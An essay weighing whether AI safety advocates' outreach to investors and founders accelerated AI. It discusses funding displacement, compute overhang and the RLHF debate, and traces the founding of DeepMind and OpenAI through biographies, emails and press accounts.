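Suppose an AI company wants to raise $100 million and investors offer it $300 million. An investor worried about AI risk who puts in $20 million adds nothing to the company's budget, because someone else would have bought those shares. This displacement happens when capital is abundant and the founders are already credible. Tallinn says Anthropic would have found funding anyway.

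Suppose two unknown founders want $2 million for an idea that most investors find ridiculous, and only one person is willing to fund it. If that person says no, the founders may lose a year looking for someone else, or give up. Displacement therefore fails in early, unfashionable fields, such as AGI in 2010. It can also fail for a non-profit, as OpenAI was at first, because a non-profit can't offer ordinary investors the return they want. Other donors would have had to fill the gap, and there were fewer of them than investors.

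An investor may give a company money sooner without increasing the total it raises. If the company would have raised the same $100 million six months later, the investment speeds up its work by at most six months, and by less if the company could have kept working in the meantime. A famous investor may also persuade others to invest, which would add to the effect of their own money.

A worried investor's money can increase total AI funding even if it completely displaces another investor's money at one company. The displaced investor still has $20 million, and the field gains that amount if it goes to a rival AI company rather than into office buildings. Defenders usually consider only the first company's finances, which is too narrow for judging the pace of the whole field.

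A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggested that a worried venture capitalist should ask what would happen without them, and whether they have any influence over the companies they fund. The answer to the first question can change between funding rounds, because a start-up's only willing backer at first may be one of fifty by the time it has a product.

### Overhang

People who make the overhang argument can accept that the outreach brought some capabilities forward. They think slower progress later offsets part of that speedup.

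A better training method may be of little use until computers are large enough to exploit it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some support for this. In small models, all the improvements it tested together cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 8. It estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times after accounting for the fact that some improvements help more at larger scale. Anyone who had discovered all these methods years earlier, on small computers, would therefore have gained much less from them at first.

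A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), apparently Christiano, thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the overall timeline forward by only half a year, because developing better chips, training researchers and finishing products would still take time. He also suggested that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, AI might have reached its 2023 level in 2018, only five years early.

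This argument works only if whatever limits later progress arrives when it would have anyway. Early success can make it arrive sooner. If a popular chatbot persuades investors to pay for more data centres and chip factories, the computers also come sooner, and the lead may last or even grow. It is therefore more plausible that an early lead later disappeared for an obscure research result in 2012 than for a hit product in 2022.

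A little evidence suggests that a speedup in progress isn't offset by a slowdown later. Another commenter described unpublished work at AI Impacts, a research group, that looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that progress slowed after a large advance. The commenter called the work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, so it is only weak evidence.

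### Christiano on RLHF, and the reply

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers high scores.

henryaj considers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) essential to the technology the movement feared. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and in 2023 he argued that it had done little to speed AI up. He wrote that developers could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and could fix obvious faults with cruder tricks. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody else became more certain to develop it. He expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of total progress, because there were few of them and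 they weren't trying to speed AI up. He thought that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had shortened AI timelines by a few days.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied that markets aren't that efficient. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might not occur to anyone else for years. They also argued that small gains compound, and that closing an overhang itself advances capabilities. If every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the total could be large. For example, a hundred people who each sped AI up by three days would bring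 it forward by 300 days.

The point about markets is the best of these. It casts doubt on Christiano's assumption that somebody else would have done the work soon, although, according to the same reply, something like RLHF might have come along eventually. A critic commenting on Christiano's post argued more specifically that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without him. But Schulman also worked at OpenAI, so this argument is only about replacing one researcher and can't show that the company was replaceable.

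Conjecture's other example, chain-of-thought prompting, is weaker. According to the reply, a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew for years before the technique spread that they could ask a model to work through a problem step by step. One commenter objected that it became popular at about the time models became capable enough to benefit from it. If so, the delay barely slowed AI progress, because the technique was of little use until models were larger.

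The compounding argument fails in the form Conjecture gave it. A commenter pointed out that if capabilities grow exponentially, a jump saves only the time everyone else would have needed to make the same progress. If C is the level of capability and k a constant, then

dC/dt = kC

and multiplying C by m brings every later level forward by ln(m)/k, whenever the jump happens. If capabilities double every year, a 10% jump saves about 50 days in 2017 and about 50 days in 2022. Conjecture would be right if growth were faster than exponential, as it might be if AI systems did much of the research. With dC/dt = kC², a 10% jump removes one eleventh of the remaining time, which is about eleven months if there are ten years to go and about two months if there are two. But the reply doesn't show that progress follows that curve.

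The reply is correct that closing an overhang advances capabilities, but Christiano had already accepted this. He claimed that slower progress later would offset some of the harm. The concern that small accelerations add up is fair, but its importance depends on how small they are. One commenter supposed that at most 10% of AI researchers work on existential safety, and that each of them speeds up capabilities 10% as much as someone working on capabilities directly. Together they would then contribute about 1% as much as the whole field. The commenter thought many people in the movement would put each safety researcher's relative contribution closer to 100%, which would raise the total to 10%.

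The critic under Christiano's post disputed his claim that RLHF made little commercial difference, which the reply barely addresses. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and about $10 billion of extra investment in AI to ChatGPT. Christiano thought the free, easy-to-use chat window mattered more. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Others thought it behaved badly because Microsoft had trained it poorly.

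Christiano and the critic ended up disagreeing less than this suggests. Christiano estimated that AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are guesses, but they are far shorter than the years that some critics of OpenAI have in mind.

Another commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway, so his work must have been neutral. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. That seems right, but it applies to the harm from RLHF as well as the benefit.

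Christiano's argument also covers only one technique, RLHF. He thought there was a better case against safety-motivated people who had helped train the language models themselves. Someone could accept his argument and still believe that founding OpenAI brought those models forward by years.

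## The view that engagement was worth some acceleration

Some defenders of the outreach accept that it sped AI up and still think it left the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it granted OpenAI $30 million, took this position on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves people less time to prepare, which is bad if nothing else changes, but he didn't think it was "the only consideration". In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote of his own work that if RLHF had sped AI up, that harm "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects".

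Few people have tried to make the comparison with numbers. Most of the argument is about which benefits belong in it.

### Credit for the whole movement

In March 2026, critics commenting on the LessWrong post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* blamed the AI safety movement for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. By that standard, he argued, the movement had also produced a public record of people who worried about AI early, for altruistic reasons, and spent years trying to solve the problem. It had also become one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

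He wasn't confident about it. He called it "pretty plausible", though not obvious, that the movement had done much more harm than good.

Another participant, whose reasons were close to Habryka's, was more positive. This person thought anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes, and doubted that the acceleration had been large enough to cost society much time for useful improvements. Without the movement, people would face the same dangers "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". The last part sounds wrong, since AI would arrive later in that world. But it makes sense if preparation starts only when people notice the danger:

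useful preparation time = (date dangerous AI arrives) − (date serious preparation starts)

As an invented example, suppose outreach brought dangerous AI forward from 2034 to 2032, but also brought the start of serious preparation forward from 2022 to 2015. People would then have 17 years to prepare instead of 12. But the years aren't equally useful. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing AI risk in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Gaining seven early years with a few dozen people might not make up for losing two late years with a thousand.

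Some evidence supports the benefits Habryka listed. When the AI researcher David Krueger testified to Canadian politicians (published on openparliament.ca), he had to answer the claim that talk of human extinction is a corporate publicity stunt. He could reply that the concern goes back decades, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Best practices already exist*, by the founder of a training programme in the field, gives the last decade of field-building most of the credit for competent government agencies on AI. It also counts 39 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023.

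But some of these benefits would have come anyway. One sceptic within effective altruism pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* had shown the public a dangerous AI in 1968, and that companies have commercial reasons to study how their models work, because customers don't want a black box. The sceptic added that a group called Good Ancestors had probably contributed to the Australian government's plans for an AI safety institute, but that the government might have acted without the group, since official statements mostly stressed deepfake pornography and jobs. Even 80,000 Hours, which thinks the safety field would have grown far less without deliberate effort, attributes some of the growth to the arrival of advanced language models. Defenders who discount the harms because somebody else would have built ChatGPT should therefore discount the benefits too, since somebody else's ChatGPT would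 also have drawn people into safety research.

Some of the apparent benefits may be costs. *What just happened?* argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of "alignment research" towards making AI more capable. If so, part of the safety field's growth sped up AI development. The essay also includes a first-person recollection of downvoting a post on the subject before ChatGPT, probably for fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is only one person's memory, but it illustrates how people who want influence over a company hesitate to criticise it, a cost that defenders of engagement tend to leave out.

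The biggest problem with Habryka's argument as a defence of outreach to the wealthy is that it adds up the effects of the whole movement. A philosopher who writes a book about AI risk and an advocate who persuades a billionaire to back a start-up both belong to the movement, but the good done by the book doesn't justify the start-up. Habryka would probably agree, since he thinks some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved.

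### Better people at the front

A narrower defence is that someone was going to lead the field, and it is better if the leader takes the danger seriously. Karnofsky guessed that OpenAI was much more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He was hardly neutral, since he was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and shared a house with Amodei, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in *OpenAI general support* (2017).

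A LessWrong commenter with no obvious stake made a similar judgment. Ten years earlier, this person had expected AGI to come from finance or from "blind mercenary orgs" such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. The commenter thought that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was "way better", and that Yudkowsky deserved the credit for it, whatever he thought of the result. The comparison is odd because Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. The commenter seems to have meant DeepMind's culture, which may well differ from Google's, but Google still controls DeepMind's budget.

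Others argue that the executives' public statements help campaigners, who can quote the head of an AI company admitting that AI could kill everyone. One defender asked a critic of the companies to imagine Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia in the lead instead, with bosses who dismissed AI risk as "sci-fi nonsense". Someone objected that the executives send mixed signals, and that the fair comparison was with the same executives speaking plainly. The defender answered that without the three companies being criticised, campaigners would be dealing with Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia. That is the right comparison for judging the outreach. Mixed signals are a reason to want better behaviour from Altman or Amodei, but they don't show that campaigners would be better off without the two men.

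Krueger also thought the chief executives deserved credit for acknowledging the risks. But he thought they were desperate for something to defuse the race and generally didn't believe anything could. An executive who feels this way may give a campaigner a useful quotation without slowing development.

The argument also depends on whether the careful company replaced an indifferent one or competed alongside it. If OpenAI took the place of a company that would have built the same systems with less care, the world got a better leader with little acceleration. If OpenAI was an extra competitor, Google was still in the race and now had a reason to hurry. So a defender who concedes that OpenAI caused a lot of acceleration also gives up some of the claimed benefit, because the indifferent company is still competing. The defender can reply that a careful company at the front sets standards that others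 have to follow. That may be true, but it depends on how the company behaves once it leads, which the founders' worries can't establish.

Those worries may also have less effect as a company grows. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes Dario Amodei's view in 2022 that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art, because researchers need them to study the latest safety problems. He also thought it shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other companies or stoke excitement about them. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and it was one of the companies setting the pace. Amodei may be as worried as ever, but a company that has to compete for customers and staff will still end up doing much of what its competitors do.

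### Money that cares

Jaan Tallinn described the financial version of this defence in April 2023, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, saying he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". On this argument, somebody will own the shares in a promising AI company, and it might as well be a person who will press for caution and spend the profits on safety.

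This defence is stronger the more fully a worried investor's money displaces other investment. If the worried investor buys $20 million of shares that an ordinary investor would otherwise have bought, and the shares rise tenfold, safety research can gain $180 million without the company's work going any faster. The other defences have to justify some acceleration, but with full displacement there is almost none to justify. The defence is weaker when displacement is incomplete or the displaced money goes to a rival. Tallinn saw this difficulty with Anthropic, whose creation he welcomed but also called "proliferation". By then he had also concluded that his plan had failed.

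The profits also arrive late, because shares in an AI company become very valuable when its systems become very capable. That leaves the least time to spend the money on safety. A participant in the March exchange expected a lot of new funding from Anthropic's donors and thought good people and projects would then be scarce. Training those people takes time, and more money can't always speed it up.

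Not all of the money will go to AI safety, either. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. One effective altruist estimated this at about $37.8 billion at the valuations of the time, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had disbursed in its history. But this person was arguing for AI work to people who care about global health and animal welfare, and expected much of the money to go to those causes. That may be an excellent use of the money, but it would not offset the danger from faster AI.

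Soon after Open Philanthropy's grant, Hoffman raised the opposite worry in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. If OpenAI's research had little to do with controlling superintelligence, its reputation for safety would draw money and attention away from organizations like MIRI that did work on the problem. This looks wrong for the field as a whole, since safety funding has grown enormously, but that growth doesn't show whether the $30 million grant would have done more good elsewhere.

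### Did the benefits need billionaires?

Much of the credit Habryka claims for the movement belongs to writers, researchers and student organisers. In the 2023 survey behind *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 20% of respondents named the careers charity 80,000 Hours among their four biggest influences, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Several writers, including Bostrom, were each named by 4% or 5%. No investor in AI companies appears by name among the common answers, though 4% named Open Philanthropy and 2% named the FTX fund.

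Those programmes still needed money, usually from wealthy donors. Marius Hobbhahn's career is a good example. In his first week at university in 2015, someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence*. He later did safety research on a grant, joined a training programme called MATS, and used starting capital from safety donors to found Apollo Research, which was set up to test AI systems for deception. He needed donors at several points, but none of them had to have founded or invested in an AI company.

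Neel Nanda's career is stronger evidence for the defenders' view. He now does safety research at Google DeepMind, but he discovered he was suited to studying the inner workings of AI models while working under Chris Olah at Anthropic. A safety-minded company seems to have given him training that a charity might have struggled to provide. But Olah was working at Google in 2015, so Nanda might have found a similar mentor without Anthropic.

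Public campaigning depends even less on the wealthy. *Best practices already exist* describes how one employee of the campaign group ControlAI got a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to speak on the record, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

Asking rich people for donations seems much easier to defend than encouraging them to start or fund AI companies. But advocates can't control what their listeners do next. Musk gave $10 million for safety research and co-founded OpenAI in the same year. If the same fears led him to do both, the advocates who strengthened those fears share responsibility for both.

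### How many months are the benefits worth?

One critic of Open Philanthropy's grant argued that it could be a serious mistake even if it contributed only 0.001% to speeding up the race. Someone replied that making AI 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be "an amazingly good trade". If AGI was 20 years away at the time, a 0.001% speedup would bring it less than two hours closer. The critic thought the true figure was far higher. They leaned towards thinking that a 0.1% speedup, about a week, would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but were unsure enough that they could be talked out of it.

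They disagreed so much because neither had said how much a week was worth. Suppose engagement lowered the chance of catastrophe by B percentage points and brought dangerous AI forward by m months, and that each month of delay would have removed r percentage points of risk. Engagement was worth the acceleration if

B > r × m

and it breaks even when m = B / r. For a benefit of one percentage point, a number chosen only for illustration, the break-even points are:

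| Risk that a month of delay removes | Acceleration that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 100 months |
| 0.1 points | 10 months |
| 0.5 points | 2 months |

Christiano estimates that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI by 1 to 4 weeks, which would be acceptable in every row of the table. A speedup of three years would be acceptable only in the first row. In the last row, it would add 18 percentage points to the risk, which is more than some people's estimate of the total risk.

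Nobody has measured r, which surely changes over time and depends on which months were lost. If outreach brought both ChatGPT and AGI forward by a year, researchers lose a year without a comparable model to study, but still have the same number of years between the two. If it brought only AGI forward, they lose a year in which they would have had good models and many more colleagues. Someone who thinks safety research was nearly impossible before modern language models should put r close to zero for the first kind of loss and much higher for the second.

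The benefit is just as hard to estimate. A participant in the March exchange guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, but didn't think 10 was a crazy figure. That tenfold range is enough to move someone from one row of the table to the next.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by researchers at Conjecture, concludes that merely plausible arguments for advancing capabilities aren't good enough. The table partly supports this. A defender who underestimates the acceleration by a year misses six points of risk if each month adds 0.5 points, while a critic who overestimates it by a year is wrong by about a tenth of a point if each month adds 0.01. But critics can also make a serious mistake by underestimating B, since if advocates had kept quiet to avoid speeding up AI, they would also have given up any safety their warnings produced.

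## Whether warnings about AI led to DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI both have founding stories in which someone worried about AI meets a wealthy person. The stories are roughly true, but a warning can lead to a company in very different ways. It might give the founders their goal, or only get them an introduction they could have found elsewhere.

The evidence also varies from link to link. Some links are documented in records from the time or by reporters who talked to many of the people involved. Others are claims by someone with a stake in the story. The rest, including many of the claims about cause, are inferences from the order of events.

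OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind. Its founders wanted to compete with Google, and DeepMind was the part of Google that frightened Musk most. If outreach helped create DeepMind, it therefore also contributed indirectly to OpenAI's founding.

### What Legg and Hassabis already believed

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* that a talk Legg gave in 2009 caused the company's founding. Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, because algorithms were improving, more data was going online and computers were getting faster. Towards the end, he warned that such a system would do things people couldn't control. When somebody in the audience complained that he had offered no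 remedy, Legg giggled as he repeated the question.

Mallaby thinks he laughed because human extinction is too absurd to consider with a straight face. Legg had told one audience that superintelligence was coming, roughly how it would come, and that it might be a disaster. It is hard to say whether such a talk warns people about superintelligence or promotes it.

Legg's words are on video, but the claim about their effect is Mallaby's judgment, based on interviews with Hassabis and about 100 other people inside AI. Mallaby's own account gives some reason to doubt it. Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17, having read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and machines, and concluded that a big enough computer could do whatever a human brain does. In Mallaby's view, Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university, and he started a company only because no university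 would have let him.

So the warnings can't have given Hassabis his goal, but they may have helped him find a co-founder, Legg. A blogger's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a circle that included Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Legg already belonged to that circle and didn't need persuading that AI mattered, so it would be odd to count his beliefs as a result of outreach to the wealthy.

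### The meeting with Thiel

In 2010 Hassabis needed money, and most investors thought his idea was mad. According to a passage Ferriss read from the biography, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw "a deeply religious aspect to AGI".

Then Legg took Hassabis to that year's Singularity Summit. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on interviews with more than 80 people, confirms that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco and found a chessboard in the living room. He had once been the second-best under-14 player in the world, and he knew Thiel loved chess. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the reporters.

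The introduction is well documented, but Hassabis's year of preparation suggests that he had picked Thiel long before it happened and would probably have found another way to reach him. But he may have picked Thiel because Thiel was already funding work on superintelligence, in which case the outreach that mattered happened several years earlier, when Yudkowsky's work helped bring Thiel into the field. In his remark, Hassabis explained how he planned to win Thiel over but didn't say why he chose him.

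Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Mallaby puts the figure at $2 million for half the company. A founder with several keen investors doesn't usually sell half of his company for $2 million, so the price is decent evidence that no other firm was ready to invest if Founders Fund had refused.

Luke Nosek, one of the first partners at Founders Fund, was the most enthusiastic about DeepMind. He had been on the early PayPal team and had pushed the firm to put more and more money into SpaceX, and by 2010 he was looking for the next Elon Musk. Thiel was interested in Hassabis but kept his distance, and the other partners disliked the idea of a company based in London, so Nosek promised to fly there for the board meetings. A determined partner could also push a deal through because Thiel didn't let his partners vote on investments.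 He thought voting produced a portfolio of mediocre companies that nobody objected to.

The AI safety movement's outreach gave Hassabis access to an investor. In Mallaby's account, Nosek then pushed the investment through because he was taken with Hassabis and wanted to back a genius, and fear of AI played no part. This connection is more likely to have been decisive than any other in the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI, because so few other people would have funded DeepMind. But there is no sign that a warning about catastrophe persuaded the firm to invest.

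We can only infer what would have happened without Founders Fund. Hassabis would surely have kept trying, and Gammon's interest shows that Thiel wasn't the only unusual investor. A later or smaller DeepMind seems more likely than no attempt.

### Later investors and the sale to Google

Jaan Tallinn has corrected accounts that say he funded DeepMind from the start, as Thiel did. He didn't take part in the first round, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company.

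If safety-minded money is to blame for DeepMind's existence, that money was therefore mainly Thiel's, and his firm's support soon weakened. The other partners kept asking what the product would be. This exasperated Hassabis, who thought AGI would transform every product. Nosek told him that Founders Fund would lead the next round. At the last minute, the firm refused to lead the third round, but Mallaby says it still invested some money. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest further because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

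The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone thought AI was "too mainstream" in 2012. The view makes more sense given how much companies were starting to offer for AI researchers. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a paper on a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million. They held an auction instead. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Microsoft dropped out twice. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

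By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind, and nobody had needed to warn them about superintelligence to get them interested. DeepMind's dependence on unusual investors had lasted about two years.

### What Hassabis told Musk

Hassabis met Musk about two years after meeting Thiel, at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and arranged a tour of SpaceX. Over lunch there, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists and destroy them. Metz and colleagues write that this danger hadn't occurred to Musk, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

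Only Musk and Hassabis were part of the conversation, so the story presumably comes from one or both of them, and it flatters both. If it is accurate, a single remark about AI risk moved a billionaire to act, but the remark came from a developer, not a campaigner. Hassabis may well have been sincere, and he also ran a company that needed wealthy supporters. His warning worked as a sales pitch because it implied that DeepMind was building something powerful enough to ruin Musk's plan for Mars. Hassabis may have picked up the idea from the circle around Legg and Yudkowsky, in which case campaigners influenced Musk indirectly, but this is only an inference.

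According to both reviews of Mallaby's book, Musk then boasted about his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, who ran Google, and so drew Google's attention to the company. The LessWrong reviewer calls this only "possibly important". A demonstration of DeepMind's program playing Atari games had also impressed Page.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. Mallaby says Google put nearly $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the next ten years, which is more than 4,000 times what Founders Fund paid in 2010. If Musk's boast led to the sale, it brought DeepMind far more money than the safety-minded investors invested. But Facebook had also found DeepMind and offered its founders a bigger payout. Google was buying AI talent wherever it could, so it would probably have noticed the company without Musk's help.

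Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later, which gives him a motive unrelated to human extinction for starting a rival.

### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

In the same period, campaigners did reach Musk directly. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) says Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had an outsized effect on the discussion of AI. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says Altman also read it, and that he and Musk both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. This is only a reader's comment, but it fits what Altman was writing about at the time.

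In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk attended, and soon afterwards he gave the institute $10 million. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift could have funded both for five years. The outreach achieved its aim, since Musk heard the warning and paid for the research that the people warning him wanted.

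The idea that the Puerto Rico conference led to OpenAI is an inference from the dates. Altman wrote to Musk about starting an AI project four months later, but none of the published emails from 2015 mentions the conference, and Musk had apparently been worried about AI since his lunch with Hassabis. The conference may have strengthened his fear and introduced him to people who shared it.

### Who proposed OpenAI, and when

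The New York Times account begins with an argument between Musk and Page at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page described a future in which people would merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later described the insult as "the last straw". A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and the reporters say this dinner led to OpenAI.

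The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* make it possible to check the order of events:

- 25 May 2015: Altman asks Musk whether Y Combinator should start an AI project. Musk replies that it is "probably worth a conversation".
- 24 June: Altman sends a plan, and Musk answers "Agree on all".
- July: Musk and Page quarrel at the party.
- 14 August: DeepMind's ethics board meets at SpaceX.
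- 20–22 November: Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, discuss the legal structure and the public announcement.
- 11 December: OpenAI launches.

If the party took place in July 2015, the quarrel can't have given either man the idea, because Musk had already agreed to the plan. It could still have made him more determined to carry it out. If the guests misremembered the date and the party was in an earlier year, the quarrel could have mattered more.

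Under Altman's June plan, a team of seven to ten people would try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would govern it. Altman hoped Musk would visit about once a month to talk to the researchers, but thought Musk's public support alone would help with recruiting.

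The plan also mentions a letter about regulating AI, which Altman suggested releasing once the project was under way, with a note about the constraints he thought the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off it. Both men seem to have accepted that AI needed rules, but they agreed to start building it before asking for any. That should discourage advocates who hoped frightened executives would slow down.

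### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's founders had made an independent board a condition of the sale to Google, and it first met in a conference room next to Musk's office. According to the blogger's review, Hassabis invited Musk onto the board to prevent hard feelings.

According to Mallaby, whom the LessWrong review quotes, Hassabis thought that Musk and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who later sat on OpenAI's board, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Taken literally, this account would mean that DeepMind's most important competitor originated in a safety meeting.

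The dates rule that out, because Altman had proposed the project in May and Musk had accepted the plan 51 days before the meeting. Hassabis still had good reason to be angry, since Musk sat on the ethics board of one AI company while helping to plan another. Musk may have learned something at the meeting that made him hurry, or that helped OpenAI decide what to work on. But there is no mention of the meeting in the published emails from that autumn, so any such effect is a guess.

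According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed the safest course was for a single team of elite scientists to build superintelligence in seclusion, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. Altman had used the same comparison for his own proposal. Both men may have sincerely thought a single careful project was best, but once there were two projects, neither man could have what he wanted.

### What Musk's fear paid for

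In November, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Sources put his actual donations at either $38 million or about $44 million, less than 5% of the $1 billion.

A pledge can help a new lab even if most of the money never arrives. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers, and the billion-dollar pledge made OpenAI look like a serious employer.

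Before Musk intervened, Brockman was already sending out job offers at $175,000 a year through Y Combinator's research arm, so a lab of some kind would probably have opened without the billion-dollar pledge. Musk's fear seems to have affected the lab's size and reputation more than whether it existed.

On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everybody who had agreed to join. He asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year each. The next day, OpenAI gave the founding team a $100,000 raise, which brought their salaries to $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock, and asked them to promise personally to ignore other offers.

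OpenAI's early researchers could have earned much more elsewhere. Brockman noted in February 2016 that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire from Google, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Altman told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman was reassuring his main donor, so he had reason to pass on the most stirring remarks, but the size of the pay cuts suggests that the mission did help OpenAI hire.

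By then Musk was close to panic about DeepMind, which he wrote was causing him "extreme mental stress". On 19 February 2016 he told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months. Three days later he told Brockman to raise the pay offers, because DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless it got the best people in the world.

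These emails show a frightened donor demanding faster results and paying more for staff, but they don't show that the work went any faster. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a field-altering one would take longer. He thought AI still lacked key ideas, which a donor's urgency can't supply.

OpenAI also found commercial help quickly. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Microsoft wanted to promote its cloud service and its AI software. On paper the discount was worth $50 million, more than either figure for Musk's donations. This supports the view that OpenAI could have managed without him fairly soon, although the lab already had famous staff and a billion-dollar pledge when Microsoft made the offer.

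### Which danger Musk had in mind

Yudkowsky and Bostrom are best known for warning that a superintelligent machine might be impossible to control, whoever built it. In the emails, Musk worried more about who would control it. He wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". When a New York Times reporter asked him in April 2016 about Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of his fears, he drafted a reply saying that AI's power should be widely distributed, with no single company or person in control, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

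If nobody can control the machine, a second lab makes matters worse, but if the danger is that the wrong company will win, the obvious response is to start a better one. Musk evidently felt both fears, as his quarrel with Page and his gift to the Future of Life Institute show, but the second did more to justify OpenAI. The campaigners also contributed less to that second fear, since anyone who distrusted Google could have had it without reading Bostrom.

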